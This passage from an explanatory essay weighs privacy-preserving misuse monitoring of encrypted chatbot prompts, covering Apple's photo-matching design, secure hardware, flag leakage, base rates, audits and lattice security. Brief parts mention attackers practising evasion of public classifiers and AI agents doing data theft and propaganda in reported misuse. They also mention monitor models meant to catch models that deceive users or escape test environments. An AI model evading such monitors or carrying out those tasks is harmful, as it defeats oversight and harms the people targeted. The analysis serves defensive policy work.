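- They can open only one bit for each prompt, or one bit for each account per month. At one bit a month, a 128-token prompt would take more than 160 years to read.

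One bit can still reveal something specific, such as whether the user has mentioned a certain politician. A provider could learn this without disguising anything, by training its classifier to detect the politician's name. The key holders therefore also have to approve a fixed version of the classifier and check that the provider runs it.

### Apple's limit of 30 matches

Apple dealt with several of these problems in its design for a system to detect child sexual abuse material. It announced the system in August 2021 but never launched it. The system would have checked photos uploaded to iCloud, Apple's storage service, against a list of known illegal images. Apple could have opened information about the matching photos only after an account exceeded a set number of matches.

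*A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System* (Pinkas, 2021) describes two layers of encryption. For every photo, the phone uploads a "safety voucher" containing a fingerprint of the photo and a low-resolution copy. The inner layer uses a key the phone made for the whole account. The outer layer contains one share of that account key, and Apple's server can remove the outer layer only if the photo matches an image on the list.

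The phone can't determine whether a photo matched. Its software includes the list with every fingerprint scrambled using a secret number stored only on Apple's servers. The phone combines its photo's fingerprint with a scrambled entry and derives the outer key from the result. The server can derive the same key only if the fingerprint matches the entry.

The shares work like points on a curve. If the curve is a straight line and the account key is the height where it crosses the vertical axis, any two shares determine the line and reveal the key, but one share is consistent with every possible key. A more complicated curve takes more points to determine. With Apple's limit of 30, the server would need 31 shares.

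Apple's *Security Threat Model Review* (2021) explains how the company chose a limit of 30 matches. In a test on 100 million harmless photos, its fingerprinting method produced three false matches. Apple assumed a much higher rate of one in a million, and assumed that every photo library was larger than the largest real one. It then looked for a limit that would keep the chance of wrongly exposing any given account below one in a trillion. At the assumed rate, a library would need about six million photos before the chance of more than 30 false matches reached one in a trillion.

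Misuse classifiers make far more mistakes. Over 1,000 prompts, the same one-in-a-trillion standard would require a limit of about 12 flags at a false positive rate of 0.05%, and about 60 at 2%. Both figures assume errors are independent. But a chemist's prompts resemble each other, so if one triggers a false flag, others probably will too, and the real risk for that person is much higher than one in a trillion.

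Apple also wanted to hide how many matches an account had below the limit, so the phone added decoys that looked like matches to the server but contained no usable share. Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI (ftPSI-AD)* objects that Apple never quantified the uncertainty this creates. Suppose that phones add 30 decoys on average, give or take about 5 or 6. That variation would hide one real match, but an account with 25 real matches would show about 55 in total and stand out, even though it was still below the limit.

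In Apple's system, a user can't report false results, because the phone doesn't know the results. But a user with modified software can withhold photos or send vouchers filled with meaningless data. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges that the protocol need not give the right output if the client is malicious, because such a client can always hide some of its data.

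To open a photo of its choice, a dishonest Apple would have had to put that photo on the list, and Apple (2021) describes several obstacles to this. The list would contain only images that child safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions had submitted independently. Every phone would receive the same list, with a published fingerprint that auditors could check. Apple's staff would also look at the low-resolution copies before reporting anyone.

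Most of these safeguards could apply to a misuse classifier. A provider could publish a fingerprint of its classifier, use the same version for everyone and have organisations in two countries approve it. The encryption would be harder to reuse, because its outer layer opens only when two fingerprints match exactly, whereas a classifier's score only has to reach a cut-off. An encrypted service would still need key holders to open the result, which might be a single bit indicating whether an account's count has reached its limit.

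Pinkas thought Apple's design struck an excellent balance between privacy and usefulness. Apple paused it after widespread criticism and dropped it in December 2022, saying companies could protect children without combing through personal data, as KSL NewsRadio's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos* reports. The following year, Apple's director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, gave more detailed reasons in a reply to a child safety group, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023). He said the system could have given data thieves new ways in, led to bulk surveillance and created a desire to search encrypted messages for other content, according to the summary in IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). Better cryptography wouldn't have resolved these concerns, because none of them is about a fault in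 the cryptography.

### Secure hardware that releases only flags

A provider can also run both the chatbot and the classifier on readable text inside secure hardware and release only the flag. Before sending a prompt, the user's device requests an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware identifying the program it is running. The device sends the prompt only if the attestation matches the program's published fingerprint.

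In principle, this arrangement handles both hard cases. The classifier reads the same text as the chatbot, so the user doesn't have to report anything and can't swap in a different text. The provider can't submit a disguised prompt, because the program has no function for opening one, and adding such a function would change the program's fingerprint. Attestation also provides evidence of the calculation that produced the flag, which the key holders in the previous arrangement lacked.

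Secure hardware already protects AI services with very large numbers of users. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes how WhatsApp runs private text chats with Meta's AI assistant on AMD processors and Nvidia graphics processors. The design keeps the readable text from the server's operating system and from Meta's administrators. A misuse monitor would deliberately let one bit of information leave the protected hardware.

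In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, question whether secure hardware can keep messages private when AI features process them on a company's server. End-to-end encryption gives a mathematical guarantee that the company running a messaging service can't read the messages, but AI features, they say, make that guarantee less clear. They worry less about features that run entirely on the user's device, but some features need too much computing for that.

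dkg, in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, puts the objection more bluntly: confidential cloud computing has shaky foundations, especially against a company as powerful as Meta. Meta designs the service, writes the program and runs the machines. A privacy-minded service, in this view, would start by running the AI on the user's own device.

An audit of WhatsApp's system gives these worries some support. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several vulnerabilities that broke the service's privacy model. Trail of Bits found them before launch, and Meta has patched them all. Many such problems come from inputs that the attestation doesn't cover. For instance, if a program reads a settings file that isn't part of its fingerprint, someone could change the program's behaviour without changing the fingerprint.

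Defenders of secure hardware have several replies. Schneier, in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that secure hardware separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it, so a dishonest provider can't succeed alone. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* answers two recent attacks on Intel and AMD chips, Wiretap and Battering RAM, by noting that the chipmakers never promised protection against people with physical access to the machine. It adds that Signal, the encrypted messaging app, relies on secure hardware to help users find their contacts.

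The reply about physical access is weaker for misuse monitoring than for most uses. A provider that owns its servers has physical access to them, and the hardware is supposed to keep that provider out. The provider would only need to break into one machine and send a targeted user's prompts there. Some services pass requests through outside relays so that the operator can't tell who sent each one. A misuse monitor partly defeats this protection, because the provider has to know which account a flag belongs to.

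Outside inspection could make the chips more trustworthy. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* finds the reasons for using secure hardware compelling but takes its many problems seriously. A reader commenting on the post argues that any effective AI regulation will need a new law anyway, which could require chip makers to let outside experts audit their designs under a confidentiality agreement.

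Other replies compare secure hardware with what people have now. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, by Barczentewicz, argues that people who don't feel safe asking an AI system about a worrying symptom may not ask at all, and that a technical barrier is worth more than a provider's promise. *AI Assistants*, by de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues, considers secure hardware an improvement on sending readable text to a company but no substitute for end-to-end encryption. It says FHE could match end-to-end encryption but is far from practical for AI models. Bel-0 has since narrowed the speed gap, but it still costs far more to run than an ordinary model.

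Moxie Marlinspike, best known for Signal, objects to the monitoring itself. He runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read, and accuses the AI safety movement of building "a machinery of mass surveillance" (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*). His objection would still apply if the flag came from a perfectly secure chip, or if a dozen independent key holders had agreed to open it.

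## What users and providers gain and lose

If one of these arrangements works, the provider can read only the flags. Its staff and contractors can no longer read users' conversations, a thief who copies its records gets only ciphertexts, and investigators who want the text have to go to the user or the key holders. But the provider has to judge users by one-bit flags that it can't check.

### How much one flag reveals

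A flag has two possible values, so it gives the provider at most one bit of information on average. A four-way bucket gives at most two bits, because two binary digits are enough to number four buckets. A 128-token prompt contains up to about 2,000 bits.

A flag carries a full bit only if the monitor flags half of all prompts. If it flags a share f, the average information per prompt is

H = f × log₂(1/f) + (1 − f) × log₂(1/(1 − f)).

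For a monitor that flags one prompt in 1,000, H is only 0.011 bits. This is an average over both results, and a flag reveals much more information than a pass.

| Result | Share of prompts | Information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not flagged | 99.9% | 0.0014 bits |
| Flagged | 0.1% | 10 bits |

If the classifier flags one user in 1,000, the provider learns almost nothing about each user who isn't flagged. It learns ten bits about the user who is, which is as much information as it takes to pick one name from a list of 1,000.

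Buckets reveal more than a flag. Suppose 97% of prompts are rated low, 2% medium, 0.9% high and 0.1% severe. Each result then reveals 0.23 bits on average, twenty times as much as the flag, mainly because the provider also learns which 2.9% of prompts are rated medium or high. A provider that never acts on medium prompts can have the server merge that bucket with low before anyone decrypts the result.

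The number of bits revealed also doesn't measure how sensitive the information is. OpenAI's moderation endpoint has a category for self-harm, and many people would rather show their employer a hundred ordinary prompts than a single self-harm flag.

### Asking again about the same prompt

If the server keeps an encrypted score, the provider can change the cut-off and have the flag decrypted again. For example, the provider might change the cut-off four times in a year for a stored score of 171 on a scale from 0 to 255.

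| Month | Cut-off | Flag | What the provider now knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 180 | 0 | The score is between 0 and 179 |
| March | 160 | 1 | Between 160 and 179 |
| June | 170 | 1 | Between 170 and 179 |
| September | 175 | 0 | Between 170 and 174 |

Four ordinary-looking changes narrow the score to five possible values. With the bisection method described earlier, eight flags would give the exact score, as would four bucket results with new boundaries each time. Key holders have to keep a tally for every stored score, because they would see nothing wrong if they considered each request separately.

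An exact score can reveal words in the prompt. In the small word-count classifier described earlier, the scores for "untraceable", "poison" and "recipe" add up to 12. If no word occurs twice, no other combination of words adds up to 12, so that score reveals all three. A large neural network's score is much harder to trace back to the text, because a huge number of prompts share each score.

A provider can recover content by combining the flags of several classifiers, even if the classifiers are neural networks. Suppose it wants to know which of 1,000 topics a prompt is about. It numbers the topics in binary and trains ten classifiers, the first to flag every topic whose first digit is 1, the second to flag every topic whose second digit is 1, and so on. If bankruptcy is topic 613, or 1001100101 in binary, a prompt about bankruptcy produces that row of flags. Each classifier would cover about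 500 unrelated topics, which an inspector would probably find odd. But a set of narrow classifiers built only to detect misuse works similarly. OpenAI's thirteen category flags have 8,192 possible combinations, although most of them will rarely or never occur.

With k one-bit answers, a provider can sort prompts into at most 2ᵏ groups, however strong the encryption is. So the number of decryptions the key holders permit matters as much as the encryption. The provider can often manage with fewer decryptions. For example, the server can merge the thirteen category flags into one while they are still encrypted. The provider then learns whether a prompt was flagged, but not whether it was for violence or self-harm, which call for very different responses.

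### Ten million prompts

Suppose a provider scores 10 million prompts, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Its classifier detects 95% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

- There are 1,000 harmful prompts, and the classifier flags 950 of them.
- There are 9,999,000 harmless prompts, and the classifier flags 9,999 of them.
- The total is 10,949 flags, of which 8.7% are right.

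A flag is still strong evidence, because it raises the chance that a prompt is harmful 868-fold, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 12.

The result depends heavily on how common misuse is:

| Harmful prompts | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 9,990 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | 9,999 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

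The number of flags is nearly the same in the last two rows. A provider would normally read a sample of flagged prompts to find out which row describes its situation, but it can't do that when the prompts are encrypted.

For half of the flags to be right when 1 in 10,000 prompts is misuse, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, less than a tenth of the assumed rate. The assumed rate is optimistic for some classifiers. Llama Guard's false positive rate in the HE-Guardrail tests was 1.83%, which would produce 183,000 false flags.

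A second encrypted classifier could reduce the share of false flags. If it kept 95% of the true flags and cleared 90% of the false ones, about 900 true and 1,000 false flags would remain, so nearly half would be correct. The server can combine the two results before anyone decrypts them, so the provider still learns only one bit per prompt. The second classifier might clear fewer than 90% of the false flags, however, because both classifiers would probably flag the same harmless prompts, such as chemistry homework.

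The key holders could also try to protect individuals by reversing a random 1% of the classifier's results, so that a single flag would not prove misuse. When misuse is this rare, that would make the monitor useless, because it would add about 100,000 false flags and fewer than 1% of all flags would be correct.

### Acting on a flag without the text

On an ordinary service, human reviewers can separate the false alarms from actual misuse. If each of the 10,949 flags takes five minutes, 23 people can review them all in a working week. If they make no mistakes, they clear the 9,999 harmless prompts and the provider acts on the other 950.

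Without the text, the provider has to treat all 10,949 flags alike. If each flag came from a different account and the provider closed them all, it would shut out more than ten harmless users for every harmful one. A milder response, such as blocking the answer, does less damage when a flag is wrong, and the server can do this under encryption without anyone decrypting the flag. Decrypting it is useful mainly for action against the account, such as a suspension, where a mistake also does the most harm.

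Users can normally appeal an automated moderation decision. A human moderator then checks whether the decision was appropriate, and the outcome is used to improve the automated system. Stockwell, Wake and colleagues describe this process in *Privacy-preserving Moderation of Illegal Online Content* (2025), a study for the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. They conclude that automated moderation still needs an expert human because it has trouble with complex material and with content unlike its training data.

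A user of an encrypted service could appeal by having their device send the provider the readable prompt and a proof that it matches the stored ciphertext. Stockwell and colleagues list a related technique for encrypted messaging, message franking, which lets someone report a harmful message and prove who sent it.

This kind of appeal makes innocent people give up their privacy to clear their names, and it casts suspicion on those who refuse. Suppose 90% of the wrongly flagged users reveal their prompts and none of the rightly flagged ones do. That leaves about 1,950 users who refused, 950 of them guilty. Someone who refuses on principle is then in a group where nearly half have done something wrong, and the provider may well decide that this is enough to act on.

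The provider also can no longer learn whether misuse is rising, because a higher number of flags could come from more misuse or more false positives. Suppose misuse doubles from 1,000 prompts to 2,000. The total number of flags rises from 10,949 to 11,898, or by about 9%. Flags would rise by the same amount if misuse stayed constant and the false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 0.1095%, perhaps because chemistry students were asking more questions before exams.

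The provider also cannot train better classifiers on the misuse it catches. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, the company trained only on material that users had reported or agreed to share, except that it could use flagged conversations to train models for its safety team. An encrypted service would have to rely on volunteers' prompts, hired testers and invented examples, which cover the misuse its designers already expect.

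Much of what providers report about misuse was not on a classifier's list of categories beforehand. *On Anthropic's AI Misuse Report* (Schneier, 2026) quotes highlights from a summary of the misuse that Anthropic detected on Claude. AI agents increasingly did the reconnaissance, data theft and propaganda writing, while people chose the targets, set the goals and reviewed important outputs. Influence campaigns invented journalists and news sites, though a large volume of content often attracted little genuine engagement. Some surveillance systems kept running locally after losing access to the model. Anthropic could have learned from a row of flags that something was happening on these accounts, but not these details.

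### A secret question that can change

The provider runs a misuse classifier that gives a yes-or-no result for everything the user writes, without telling the user exactly what it tests for. The provider can replace the classifier overnight without the user's device detecting the change, because the device still sends the same kind of ciphertext.

FHE doesn't prove which computation the server ran, but Belfort points out that conventional cloud AI services don't either. A provider that can read prompts can search them for anything, so users of an encrypted service are no worse off in this respect.

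Users do lose one safeguard. When the provider can read prompts, a reviewer looking for weapons requests would notice if the queue filled with prompts about a politician, and could object or tell a journalist. If nobody sees the flagged text, the provider's own staff may not notice that the classifier is being used for a different purpose.

Outsiders could audit the classifier, but this conflicts with keeping it secret. If a provider publishes its classifier, anyone can check what it looks for, and attackers can practise evading it on their own computers.

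Auditors could test a secret classifier by sending it prompts and examining the flags. This would reveal a broad change, such as flagging all political talk, but a narrow one is much harder to find. If the provider flags a name that occurs in 1 of 100,000 prompts, an auditor who tests 10,000 random prompts has a 9.5% chance of including that name. An auditor who already suspects the name could check it with one prompt.

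The provider could also show the whole classifier to a few inspectors under a confidentiality agreement. They could examine its training data, which is probably the best place to look for a hidden purpose. They would learn less from the model's 8 billion weights, because nobody can read a list of forbidden topics from them.

If a guard model follows a written policy, the policy can be public while the weights stay secret. Users then know what the model is meant to flag, but attackers can't practise against it. The key holders would check that the server used the published policy, but someone could still have trained the weights to flag things the policy doesn't mention.

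Any audit also takes time. Anthropic loosened its biology classifiers about two months after it released Fable 5, and a provider facing a new jailbreak would want to respond within hours. If outsiders must approve each version first, attackers can keep using the jailbreak during the review. If the provider can make emergency changes without approval, it can also change the classifier to check prompts for something other than misuse.

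### Metadata and old scores

Encryption hides what a prompt contains but not that someone sent it. Belfort says the information still visible to its server includes each request's time, network address and size. A commercial provider would usually also know the account and payment details.

Bel-0's traffic grows by roughly 9 kilobytes for each token it streams back, so anyone watching the connection can estimate an answer's length if the user's device stops the stream when the answer ends. Padding every answer to the same length, as HE-Guardrail does, prevents this.

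Metadata makes a flag much more revealing. A self-harm flag on an anonymous prompt doesn't identify anyone, but someone who also knows that the prompt was the last of fourteen sent between two and four in the morning from a student residence's network comes close to knowing who the user is and what their night was like.

If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a violation, the company keeps the prompts and answers for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. A score may therefore remain for as long as five years after the text needed to check it is gone. In 2024, Anthropic listed seven years as the retention period for scores on all its products and did not limit this to flagged chats.

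On an encrypted service, the provider would be unable to check any score against its prompt, even on the first day. Someone who sends 50 harmless prompts a day would send 127,750 over seven years and, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, receive about 128 false flags. Those flags would stay on the person's record, and nobody at the provider could show that they were mistakes. The classifiers that produced the early flags would also have been retired long before.

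Deleting flags after a few weeks would prevent most of this, and a running count that decays over time needs no stored flags. The encrypted prompts and scores also need an expiry date, because the provider can run new checks on them for as long as they exist. For example, it could search a prompt from 2026 for something that nobody considered misuse until 2029.

### How long the encryption will hold

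Someone who can't decrypt a ciphertext today can keep it and try again later. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) quotes a US National Security Agency (NSA) warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. An encrypted AI service makes collection easier because the provider holds every user's ciphertexts in one place and may keep them for months.

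FHE's security depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One of these problems is learning with errors. In April 2024, Yilei Chen published a quantum algorithm for some versions of it, but the argument turned out to contain an error. Smart pointed out in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* that FHE depends on learning with errors as much as the new encryption standards do. Aaronson wrote in *That IACR preprint* that a full quantum break, which Chen didn't claim, would "lay waste" to FHE and much else.

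The results an Anthropic model found in November 2026 are more limited and have held up so far. They concern structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption faster. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, describes a quantum attack whose running time on certain structured lattices grows much more slowly with lattice size than anyone expected. Anthropic found no better attack of any kind on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case that unstructured lattices are secure.

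The attack is impractical at the sizes used in practice. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to succeed against even the smallest versions of the US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. NIST (2026), the agency that issues those standards, remains confident in them. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack's advantage appears only when the degree (the size of each structured piece, called N in earlier sections) is extremely large. The standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024.

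None of these figures is an estimate for FHE. The main standards keep the degree at 256 and add more pieces when they need more security, which leaves the new attack little to exploit. CKKS commonly uses a degree of 65,536, so the attack is more relevant to it than to the standards, though breaking CKKS this way could still be far out of reach. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon and leaves open whether improvements will threaten "other practical structured-lattice systems", a description that fits CKKS.

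TFHE's evaluation keys are structured, unlike its small ciphertexts, and contain the secret key in encrypted form. An attack on that structure would therefore expose the secret key and every prompt encrypted under it. A provider that deletes old prompts should also delete old evaluation keys, and users have good reason to keep theirs private, even though security doesn't currently depend on it.

CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. This works for setting up a connection but doesn't help with a stored FHE prompt, because the server has to remove any second layer before it can compute on the prompt. Changing schemes later doesn't help either if someone has kept a copy of the old ciphertext.

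A more immediate danger may lie outside FHE, in the connection that carries the key shares. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that unreleased models had exposed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and don't affect the post-quantum standards. The companies haven't named the affected systems, but Valsorda concludes from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect many internet connections, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. If a user's device sends shares of its FHE key to the key holders over such a connection, an eavesdropper who recorded the traffic could one day put the key together and read every stored prompt. The device should send the shares over a post-quantum connection, which most web servers and browsers already support.

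### Whether to score prompts at all

According to Constantin, Moxie Marlinspike objects that AI companies score everything users do for "badness" and pass the worst of it to human reviewers. He compares talking to a chatbot to joining a huge group chat with people one can't see, because companies store the conversations and use them for training and analysis. Encrypted scoring would address only part of his complaint. It would eliminate that store and end the human review, but it would still score everything and give each user a record of suspicion that nobody can check.

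Marlinspike has a commercial interest in this, because his chatbot, Confer, competes with the companies he criticises. His objection also goes beyond chatbots. He made the charge in Conversations with Tyler's *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance (Ep. 297)*, where he also says that law enforcement should stay deliberately imperfect and tentatively argues for surveillance based on consent. Someone with that view would not want a monitor that catches every offender, even if it never made a mistake. A check the user requested, like SealCall's on a company's own agent, should trouble him much less.

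Marlinspike would rather have companies watch the models than the users. Constantin describes his proposal as a set of narrow models, each trained to recognise one kind of bad behaviour, that check the general ones. This could catch a model that deceives its users or breaks out of its test environment. It is less suited to the campaigns in Anthropic's misuse report, where each task the model did may have looked ordinary. Catching the people behind those campaigns requires some information about what they are doing over time, which Marlinspike doesn't want companies to collect.

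Stockwell and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that privacy and security protections are compatible. They studied how encrypted messaging services can meet their duties under Britain's Online Safety Act, and they recommend trials of zero-knowledge proofs and of private matching against databases of known illegal material. They want services to judge moderation tools by how much data they expose and how well they resist evasion, as well as by accuracy. By those measures, an encrypted flag does well on exposure if key holders limit the number of decryptions, but badly on evasion if users can try new wordings without anyone reading them.

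The most promising tools for checking encrypted messages don't carry over easily to chatbots. Private matching can detect a photo that the police have seen before, but a prompt asking for help with a weapon is usually new text, so a service needs a classifier, which produces false alarms. But chatbot providers have a stronger reason to check than messaging companies, because a provider's own model would write the instructions for the weapon, while a messaging company only delivers what one person writes to another.
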